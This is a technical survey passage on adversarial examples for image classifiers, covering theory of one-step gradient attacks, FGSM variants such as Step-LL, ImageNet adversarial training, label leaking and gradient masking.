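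Ilyas and colleagues also argued that local linearity is an incomplete explanation, because some adversarial examples violate it and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. But fragile features and linearity are compatible. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can predict the class, and many tiny changes along that pattern can add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

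### Existing and being easy to find

Tilted boundaries and fragile features are explanations of why a small harmful perturbation exists, but they don't explain why one gradient is enough to find it. On a rugged loss surface, the gradient at the image could point in a useless direction even with a harmful perturbation close by.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, distinguish between the existence of adversarial examples and a way to find them when they discuss a well-known geometric argument. On a high-dimensional sphere, any boundary that leaves a sizable share of the surface on each side passes close to almost every point. If images were spread over such a sphere, every classifier would have adversarial examples, but the argument doesn't identify which direction an attacker should move in to find one.

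Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had another reservation about such arguments. People classify images without being fooled in this way, so they considered the interesting cases to be those where some robust classifier exists. They looked for the cause in the network instead of the images, and proved that following the gradient finds adversarial examples in most networks with random weights. Their theorem applies to any fixed nonzero input x with d entries and to fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With high probability, following the gradient for a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output and so the predicted class. The attack takes many tiny steps, recomputing the gradient at each one.

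### One step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, reduced the many steps to one. Their network has k hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x)

The sum runs over the neurons, ψ is the activation function, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Each weight vector w_ℓ has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is fixed and has Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

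The attack adds η∇f(x) to the input x, where η has the opposite sign to f(x). With high probability this changes the class, and the step's length stays below a constant however large the input dimension d is. The perturbation is therefore of order 1/√d relative to the input. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

The proof rests on three estimates.

The output f(x) is small. Each w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian variable, and the random signs a_ℓ make the terms of the sum partly cancel. The average of f(x)² is E[ψ(X)²] for a standard Gaussian X, which does not depend on d or k.

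The gradient, (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓ, has an average squared length of about E[ψ′(X)²], which is also a constant (1/2 for ReLU). If the gradient stayed the same along the way, a step of constant length would be enough to push the output past zero.

For a smooth ψ, the gradient of f changes by only about 1/√d over a step of constant length. The second derivative of f in any fixed direction is of order 1/d, because the random signs cancel here too, and in the worst direction it is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

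To put these together, take the step

δ = −2f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If f were exactly linear, this step would turn f(x) into −f(x). The actual value differs from −f(x) by at most 2|f(x)| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's distance of x. The class therefore flips if the gradient changes by less than half its length, and in high dimensions it changes by far less.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a neuron switches on or off, so the network has no second derivative there. Bubeck and colleagues dealt with this by showing that a short step switches only a small fraction of the neurons. Their ReLU proof requires somewhat more neurons than input dimensions, and both proofs require the number of neurons to stay below an exponential function of the input dimension.

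Numerical experiments also supported the result. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the class of every one of 10,000 samples, and the step size needed hardly depended on d or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

The theorem uses a step along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses the gradient's sign. The difference is minor for these networks. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient's entries behave almost like independent Gaussian variables, and for such a gradient, a sign step changes a linear function about 80% as much (a factor of √(2/π)) as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length.

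### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, again because the functions they compute are nearly linear around the input. The narrowest layers matter most in the proof, since they limit how many dimensions a small region around the input can occupy in later layers. The bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with depth. When depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. What happens at depths between these two cases is unknown.

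Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function whose slope does not grow too fast. Earlier proofs showed that the function is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but Montanari and Wu needed to show this only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. This is hard to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. In a two-layer network, however, the gradient depends on the first layer's weights mostly through the values w_ℓ·x, and once these are fixed, the rest of the weights can be treated as freshly random.

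Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights across the image. The earlier one-step theorems did not cover such networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√d also flips the output of random convolutional networks of constant depth. Their proof covers smooth variants of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

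### From random weights to trained ones

These theorems all describe untrained networks. Random weights are almost perpendicular to any given image, which keeps the output small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x‖. Once training has aligned the weights with the images, Tanay and Griffin's objection applies again.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-step result to trained two-layer ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weight vector of each of the m neurons stays within a constant times 1/√m of its starting point. Theorists study this regime because they can prove that such networks learn and generalize. For widths between d^2.4 and roughly exp(d^0.24), one gradient step of relative size about 1/√d still flips the prediction, and with high probability every network in the regime has a robust error of at least 90% at about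 that budget. This holds for any training method, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights further. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights were allowed to move further from the start, which suggests that the theorem should not be extended to networks trained in the usual way.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with no limit on how far the weights move. The m training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network that gives each training example its own neuron is robust on such data, since flipping any label takes a perturbation comparable in length to the input. But if gradient descent with infinitely small steps fits the data, it converges to a network whose predictions can be flipped by a perturbation of length about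 √(d/m).

The same perturbation, up to sign, works for every training example. It points along Σ y_i x_i, which for classes of equal size is the direction of the difference between the class averages. The theorem requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, but in experiments the perturbation also flipped nearly all labels in much larger datasets. The result explains why harmful perturbations exist but does not establish whether one gradient step finds them, because the perturbation's direction comes from the training data rather than the gradient at an image.

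For deep networks trained on real images, the evidence is still experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a distance of a few units for most images, as the 1/√d scaling suggests, but it took many steps. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

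Whether linearity explains the success of one-step attacks also depends on how the network was trained. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on one-step attacks can resist those attacks but still fail against attacks that take several steps. This could not happen with a function that was linear over the whole perturbation budget. Later work examined the curvature of the loss in networks trained this way.

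## Targeted, least-likely-class and other one-step variants, 2016

FGSM raises the loss on the correct class without specifying which wrong class the model should predict. In 2016 several groups tried other single-step attacks, some aimed at a particular class and others using the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio compared most of them on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016).

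### The variants and their purposes

Each of these attacks computes one gradient, at the original image x. In the last three rows, g is the FGSM gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where y is the true class.

| Variant | Altered image |
|---|---|
| Step toward a chosen class t | x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)) |
| Step-LL | The same, where t is the class with the lowest probability |
| Step toward a random class | The same, with t drawn at random |
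| FGSM with the predicted label | x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, ŷ)), where ŷ is the class with the highest probability |
| Entropy version | x + ε·sign(∇ₓH), where H = −Σ p_k log p_k |
| L2-normalized gradient | x + ε·g/‖g‖₂ |
| L-infinity-normalized gradient | x + ε·g/‖g‖∞ |
| Unnormalized gradient | x + c·g, for some constant c |

The minus sign in the first row reverses the direction of the FGSM step, so the step lowers the loss computed with t as the label and raises the probability of t. Step-LL takes its choice of target, the least likely class, from a multi-step attack that the same three researchers had introduced a few months earlier in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). A random class serves much the same purpose, since most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are largely unrelated to the one in the picture.

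FGSM with the predicted label gives the same perturbation as ordinary FGSM whenever the model classifies the clean image correctly. If the model misclassifies the image, the step moves away from the wrong class and may correct the mistake. The attacker does not need to know the true label, and using the predicted label in training helps to avoid label leaking, where a model learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. The entropy version also needs no label, and it makes the model's prediction less certain, whichever class it ranks highest.

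Dividing the gradient by its L2 norm gives the best step under an L2 budget if the loss is linear. Dividing by the L-infinity norm instead changes the pixel value with the largest gradient by exactly ε and the others in proportion. This keeps the image within FGSM's budget but leaves much of that budget unused, so the predicted rise in the loss is never larger than FGSM's.

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult proposed the unnormalized version and called it "fast gradient value". It has the same direction as the L2 version, but a fixed c would barely alter an image with a small gradient. They reasoned that pixels with larger gradients should change more to raise the loss with little distortion. Their perturbations were more focused than FGSM's, which covered almost the whole image, including the background, and they did less damage to the image's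 structure.

### A three-class example

Suppose a model gives the true class of an image a probability of 0.90, the runner-up 0.09 and a third class 0.01. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the list of probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the label and 0 everywhere else:

(0.90, 0.09, 0.01) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.10, 0.09, 0.01)

These numbers are the weights of the three scores' gradients in the input gradient. FGSM pushes the true class's score down and the other two up, with nine-tenths of the upward weight on the runner-up. At any one pixel, the third class can reverse the direction of the step only if its score, relative to the true class's, is more than nine times as sensitive to that pixel as the runner-up's.

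Step-LL uses the label vector (0, 0, 1) and moves against the gradient, so its weights are

(0, 0, 1) − (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) = (−0.90, −0.09, 0.99)

Now almost all the upward push goes to the third class, and the runner-up goes down along with the true class. The same calculation works for other variants, such as the entropy version, where the weight of class k is −p_k(log p_k + H).

| Attack | True class (0.90) | Runner-up (0.09) | Third class (0.01) |
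|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Entropy version | −0.23 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Step toward the runner-up | −0.90 | +0.91 | −0.01 |
| Step-LL | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |

The sign function discards the overall scale, so only the proportions within a row matter unless the model is nearly certain. If the true class's probability rounds to 1, all of FGSM's weights become zero, which is the failure that Croce and Hein found in a CIFAR-10 defense. The Step-LL weights would then be −1, 0 and +1, so the step would still have a direction.

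However, Step-LL has to close a larger gap in score. The runner-up overtakes the true class once it gains more than log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3, on it. The third class, which Step-LL targets, has to gain log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5.

Rozsa and colleagues show a handwritten 9 for which the most similar other class was 4. Both FGSM and the unnormalized gradient made the classifier label it a 4. To produce other errors from the same image, they designed a "hot/cold" step that raises the score of one chosen class, lowers the score of the current one and gives the rest a weight of zero. The classifier labeled the 9 a 2 when they aimed this step at the second most similar class.

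### Near neighbors on ImageNet

Any mistake on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is fairly serious because the ten classes are so different. On ImageNet, the second most likely class is often similar to the true one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolflike dogs that an untargeted attack can easily make a model confuse, though the error matters little. Kurakin and colleagues called such errors uninteresting and targeted the least likely class because it usually looks nothing like the true one, so a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an airplane.

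Later measurements found that the uninteresting errors are common. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 altered images that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. About 71% were classified as one of the top five classes predicted for the original image. Dogs and their relatives make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, and 84.6% of the altered images made from those classes were classified as another of the 130. Ozbulak and colleagues used multi-step attacks, so these figures don't measure FGSM, but they are a good reason to check which kinds of error an ImageNet error rate includes.

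The top-5 error provides a partial check, counting a mistake only if the true class is not among the model's five most likely classes. At ε = 16 (on the scale from 0 to 255), FGSM caused a top-1 error of 65% but a top-5 error of 46% on one of the networks Kurakin and colleagues tested. The iterated least-likely attack, which repeats Step-LL in small steps, caused errors of 100% and 94%, respectively.

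### White-box strength

These experiments mainly attacked Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier with an error rate of about 22% on clean images. FGSM raised the error to between 63% and 69% for ε from 2 to 32. Step-LL raised it slightly more, to between 69% and 73% for ε from 2 to 16. The iterated least-likely attack, which took 20 steps of size 1 at ε = 16, caused errors on more than 99% of images.

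On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy with a budget of just ε = 2, and accuracy stayed at about that level up to ε = 32. It fell to almost zero only near ε = 128, where the noise makes the picture unrecognizable to people too. The linear estimate predicts that the loss keeps rising in proportion to ε, so it is inaccurate over distances this large.

A single step toward a class almost never gets there. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports a test on Inception v3 in which Carlini and Wagner let the attack search for whatever ε it needed:

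| Goal | One step | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 100% | 100% |
| A random class | 2% | 99% |
| The least likely class | 0% | 98% |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, got a similar result with five other ImageNet networks. They chose a target label unrelated to each image and took one step along the normalized gradient. Only 1% of the images were classified as the target by the network used to compute the gradient, and no more than 2% were by any of the others.

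Their explanation is that a one-step attack can only search along a line, and few classes lie on it. For a photograph of an anemone fish, they mapped the predictions over the plane spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction. Each of the five networks predicted between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 classes on that plane. This result comes from one photograph, but it fits the success rates. Step-LL is therefore best understood as a way of choosing a direction, and most of the errors it causes must be in classes other than its target.

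### Transfer between models

The ranking changes when the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Kurakin and colleagues trained four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initializations, a third copy with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each pair, they altered 1,000 images at ε = 16. They kept the images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, then counted how many of these altered images the other network also misclassified.

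| Attack | Top-1 error on the source network, all images | Transfer rate, top-1 | Transfer rate, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 36–51% |
| Basic iterative attack (repeated FGSM steps) | 73–79% | 30–46% | 10–18% |
| Iterated least-likely attack | 99–100% | 9–15% | 4–8% |

The strongest attack on the source network transferred worst to the other networks. Part of the gap could come from how the images were selected, because FGSM succeeds on fewer images and these may be easy ones that any attack would make any network misclassify. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving error rates for all 1,000 images. The other networks' error rates were 45% to 55% under FGSM, 40% to 51% under the basic iterative attack, and 27% to 35% under the iterated least-likely attack. FGSM's lead over the basic iterative attack is therefore small, and the least-likely attack adds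 little to the networks' errors on clean images.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights. If so, each further step uses details of the loss that other networks do not share. The paper concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model.

Adversarial images can transfer better to another model when they are made with the normalized gradient instead of its sign. Liu and colleagues compared the two using perturbations of equal L2 size made on GoogLeNet. A ResNet-152 network classified 46% of the images correctly when they were made with the sign and 25% when they were made with the normalized gradient. However, matching L2 size favors the normalized gradient, which can change some pixels by much more than the sign step does.

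Newer results support the overfitting explanation but not the advice to use a single step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made images on a ResNet-50 network with ε = 16/255 and tested them on others:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (source) | On VGG-16 | On Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% |
| Basic iterative attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% |
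| Iterative attack with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% |

The first two rows repeat the pattern of 2016. The momentum attack, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one, and this was enough to beat FGSM on all three networks. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the comparison, looks for altered images whose close neighbors also have high loss. An attack can therefore be strong on its source network and still transfer well if it does not depend on the exact position of the altered image.

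### Photographs of printed images

FGSM images also remained adversarial more often than iterated ones after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and ran Inception v3 on the cropped photographs. Each setting used 102 images, so the percentages are uncertain by several points.

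With FGSM at ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the altered images was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% in the photographs, even though the attack did not account for the camera. The network classified 79.8% of the photographed clean images correctly. For the iterated least-likely attack, accuracy rose from 1.0% before printing to 60.0% in the photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues also measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. At ε = 16 it was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for the basic iterative attack and 72.2% for the iterated least-likely attack. Smaller perturbations were more fragile, and at ε = 2 the rate for FGSM was 61.1%. They attribute the differences between attacks to the subtler perturbations of the iterative methods, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

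To represent an attacker who can choose the picture, a second round of tests used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. The destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 87.5% for the iterated least-likely attack, so high confidence on the digital image did not indicate that an iterated perturbation would still work after being printed and photographed.

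## ImageNet adversarial training and label leaking, 2016

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, training on the one-step attacks they had compared. Their networks resisted one-step attacks but failed against iterated ones. Networks trained on FGSM were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the perturbations revealed the correct label.

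### The training recipe

They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each with a batch of 32 images. At every step, each machine replaced 16 of its images with attacked versions, computed against the current weights, and left the other 16 clean. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead used each image twice, once clean and once attacked. For a batch of m images, k of them attacked, the loss was

Loss = [ Σ_clean L(θ, x_i, y_i) + λ Σ_attacked L(θ, x_i^adv, y_i) ] / (m − k + λk)

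Here λ is the weight of an attacked image relative to a clean one. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the attacked images made up half the batch but had 23% of the weight, compared with 50% in 2014.

Unlike the small networks in earlier work, the ImageNet networks also used batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of each batch during training, and using stored averages from training at test time. Kurakin and colleagues found that batch normalization worked well only if each training batch contained both clean and attacked images.

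Networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. The researchers therefore drew a new ε for each image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16. About 70% of these draws are below 8, so most of the training perturbations were small.

Training began with 10,000 steps on clean images, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training for up to 40,000 steps hardly affected clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%.

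They chose an even mix of clean and attacked images after trying other ratios. With four attacked images in each batch of 32, accuracy was 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% under Step-LL at ε = 16. With 16 attacked images, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. Attacking all 32 reduced clean accuracy to 76.3% and raised accuracy under attack only slightly, to 75.8%.

That advice does not hold for training with stronger attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with 30 steps of PGD and tested it with 2,000 steps toward a random class at ε = 16. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% after training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% after training on attacked images alone. Most of the difference came from batch normalization, because clean and attacked images produce different means and variances.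 Using separate normalization layers for each kind of image raised accuracy with the mixture to 38.3%. The 2016 comparison tested only against Step-LL, so it could not have revealed this problem.

### Accuracy under one step and under many

| Test attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Step-LL | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
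| Basic iterative | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Step-LL | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterated least-likely | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated least-likely | Step-LL | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training raised top-1 accuracy on Step-LL examples at ε = 8 from 27.2% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On MNIST, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regularizer, which would help a network that overfits a small dataset but not one that still makes many mistakes on its training images, as on ImageNet.

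A larger network recovered most of the lost accuracy. With two extra Inception blocks, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 78.1% of clean images and 74.4% of Step-LL images at ε = 16. Widening the layers also helped, and at twice the normal width, accuracy under one-step attacks was close to accuracy on clean images.

Adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of a single large step but provided almost no protection against iterated attacks. At ε = 16, the iterated least-likely attack, which took 20 small steps, left the trained network with 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under the basic iterative attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε.

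Kurakin and colleagues still expected adversarial training to give some protection against attackers who don't know the network's weights, since iterated perturbations transfer poorly between networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this expectation was wrong and that adversarial training had degraded the network's gradients.

In 2016, adding iterated examples to the training took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy without producing robustness, perhaps because the networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the following year. ImageNet took much more hardware. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, cite two earlier projects that used 53 and 128 GPUs.

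### How a perturbation can reveal the label

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% of attacked images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8, an effect they called label leaking. The attack at ε = 8 must therefore have corrected the network's mistakes on at least 12% of the images.

They define an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but incorrectly when a corresponding attack does not use it. Accuracy on attacked images exceeds clean accuracy only if many labels leak. Later work often uses the term more loosely. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) treats the higher accuracy itself as label leaking, while *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as accuracy that rises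 with ε.

The stricter definition can detect leaks that don't show up in overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it also leaked labels, on at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks corrected. Leaking therefore explains less than one percentage point of that network's robustness to FGSM.

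They attribute the effect to how simple and predictable a one-step perturbation is. For a given image and set of weights, FGSM can produce only one perturbation per label, so at most 1,000 on ImageNet. Each is a pattern of signs designed to lower the score of one class. Identifying one class in 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and the pattern has one bit for every pixel value, so the label can be recoverable even if the changes are too faint for a person to see. Zhang and Wang (2019) explain in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* that a network can decode the label from the perturbation without relying on what the image shows.

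In the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, each digit has its own fixed perturbation, which reveals the label. A linear model can't use this information, because adding the perturbation always lowers the score of the correct class. In a deep network, the correct score can fall over the first tiny part of the step, the only part the gradient measures, and then rise before the step ends. Training on FGSM images encourages this behavior because it lowers the loss at the exact point where the attack ends.

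### Why other labels and more steps remove the effect

Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph of a husky as a malamute. FGSM with the true label adds a pattern that lowers the husky score. If the network has learned during training to associate that pattern with huskies, it now classifies the photograph correctly. FGSM with the predicted label instead adds a pattern that lowers the malamute score, which does not indicate that the photograph shows a husky.

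The predicted label and the least likely class depend only on the clean image and the weights, so a perturbation computed from either one adds no information about the true class beyond what the clean image already contains. In the 2016 experiments, a network trained and tested with Step-LL classified 77.3% of clean images correctly and between 72.0% and 73.4% of attacked ones.

The effect also vanished with iterated attacks, even though these can use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues presume that iterated attacks produce more varied perturbations that are harder to predict. Later steps can also undo a first step that makes the right answer more likely, because the next gradient reflects that change.

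They recommended against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness and suggested the predicted label instead. *PixelDefend* (2017) applied this advice to training as well and also adopted the random choice of ε.

### Comparing the training attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on each of the one-step variants for 90,000 steps. They used Step-LL to test the two networks trained on variants with normalized gradients, and FGSM to test the rest.

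| Training perturbation | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Entropy version | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step toward a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Step-LL | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| L2-normalized gradient | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
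| L-infinity-normalized gradient | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

Label leaking inflates the accuracy reported for FGSM, so "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends training with Step-LL or a random target instead. Training with random signs did not help at all, as on MNIST. The L2 result is weak evidence about the effect of direction, because a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 16 hardly changes any pixel when spread over a whole ImageNet photograph.

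The predicted-label result is harder to explain. This attack differs from ordinary FGSM only on images that the network misclassifies, yet training on it added just a few points of accuracy. These figures don't support using the predicted label for training, though it may be a good choice for testing.

Accuracy in the Step-LL row rises from 72.9% at ε = 2 to 76.2% at ε = 8, although a larger ε should make the attack stronger. Kurakin and colleagues attribute such increases to label leaking. The FGSM test used true labels to make its perturbations, but the network had never trained on perturbations made that way.

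### A stronger leak on CIFAR-10

Wang and Zhang found a much larger effect of this kind when they trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8:

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Step-LL | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Step-LL from a random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |

The network trained on FGSM classified nearly every attacked image correctly but misclassified almost half of the clean ones. Step-LL training did not prevent leaking under FGSM either. The same two researchers later wrote in the feature scattering paper that avoiding the true class as a target cannot fully eliminate label leaking, which fits these results.

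In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) had already seen leaking in networks trained without true labels and offered another explanation. On CIFAR-10, they measured the correlation between the input gradient at a clean image and at its FGSM version. For a network trained on Step-LL, the average correlation became slightly negative for ε between 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further along the original gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. They also found that the gradients at Step-LL and FGSM images were similar, so training on one attack could produce leaking under the other.

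They concluded that leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. This fits the idea that the network decodes the label, since decoding requires the loss to rise and then fall along the attack direction. Their conclusion also better explains why changing the training label is not always enough to prevent leaking.

Starting the attack from a random point inside the budget worked better on CIFAR-10. The perturbation then depends on the random start as well as the label, and accuracy under FGSM dropped back below clean accuracy. But Wang and Zhang report that label leaking returned with budgets of 12 or 16, and that it was severe in one-step training on ImageNet at ε = 16, so they used two steps there.

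Step-LL is also a weaker attack than FGSM on CIFAR-10, which is a drawback for training. The FGSM-trained network with a random start kept 75.5% accuracy under Step-LL but only 55.8% under FGSM. In the table above, training on Step-LL gave 12 points less accuracy under the seven-step attack. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* also found FGSM stronger than steps toward the least likely class or a random one, and kept FGSM for training despite the risk of label leaking.

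### Leakage through batch statistics

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) encountered a leak that involved the other images in the batch. They used attacked images to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. To save time, they attacked only a fifth of the training images, with one step each, and reused the attack's backward pass to update the weights.

Attacks normally use the averages stored in the batch normalization layers, but using these with the reused gradients made training unstable, so Mei and colleagues switched to the statistics of the current batch. Training accuracy then reached 88.0% on attacked images, compared with 73.3% on clean ones.

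When the network uses batch statistics, its output for one image depends on the other images in the group, and so does the perturbation computed for that image. The network then trained on the attacked images in the same groups. Mei and colleagues concluded that information was passing between images through the shared means and variances.

Their solution came from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which trains networks to match two altered views of the same photograph. There, too, networks seemed to solve the task through batch statistics instead of learning useful features. Each GPU normalizes its own share of the batch, so shuffling the images between GPUs ensures that the two views are normalized in different groups. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies for such matching tasks, such as computing the statistics across all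 GPUs or using moving averages.

In Fast AdvProp, shuffling the attacked images before training on them brought their training accuracy back to a plausible level and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%. Shuffling changes neither an image's perturbation nor its label, so the perturbation alone cannot have caused the leak. In the label leaking of 2016, the information is in each image's own perturbation, so shuffling would not remove it. FGSM with true labels can inflate a network's measured robustness, whereas a leak through batch statistics disappears at test time, when the network uses stored averages, and leaves the network less well trained.

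## Gradient masking in models trained on one-step attacks, 2017

The 2016 adversarially trained ImageNet network resisted one-step perturbations computed from its own gradient better than those computed from the gradients of ordinary networks. Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues traced this to the training objective, which a network can satisfy without becoming robust.

### Two ways to satisfy the objective

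One-step training replaces the largest loss within the perturbation budget with the loss at a single point, the FGSM image x_FGSM:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

The weights θ affect this expression twice. They determine the loss on the attacked image, and through the gradient they also determine where the attack goes. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a minimum in at least two very different ways. In the robust solution, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss:

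L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the solution they called degenerate, the loss is low where FGSM lands but much higher elsewhere in the budget:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss can be equally low in both cases, so it does not reveal which solution a network has reached.

An image with only two pixel values shows how this can happen. The perturbed images within the budget form a square around the original, and FGSM moves to one of its four corners. Suppose the loss is high at two of the corners and the gradient points toward one of them. Training can reduce the training loss by lowering the loss at that corner, or by bending the loss surface close to the image so that the gradient points toward a corner where the loss was already low. In the second case, the loss stays high at both of the original corners. A color image of 299 by 299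 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 pixel values and 2 to the power of 268,203 corners, and the attack reaches only one per gradient computation.

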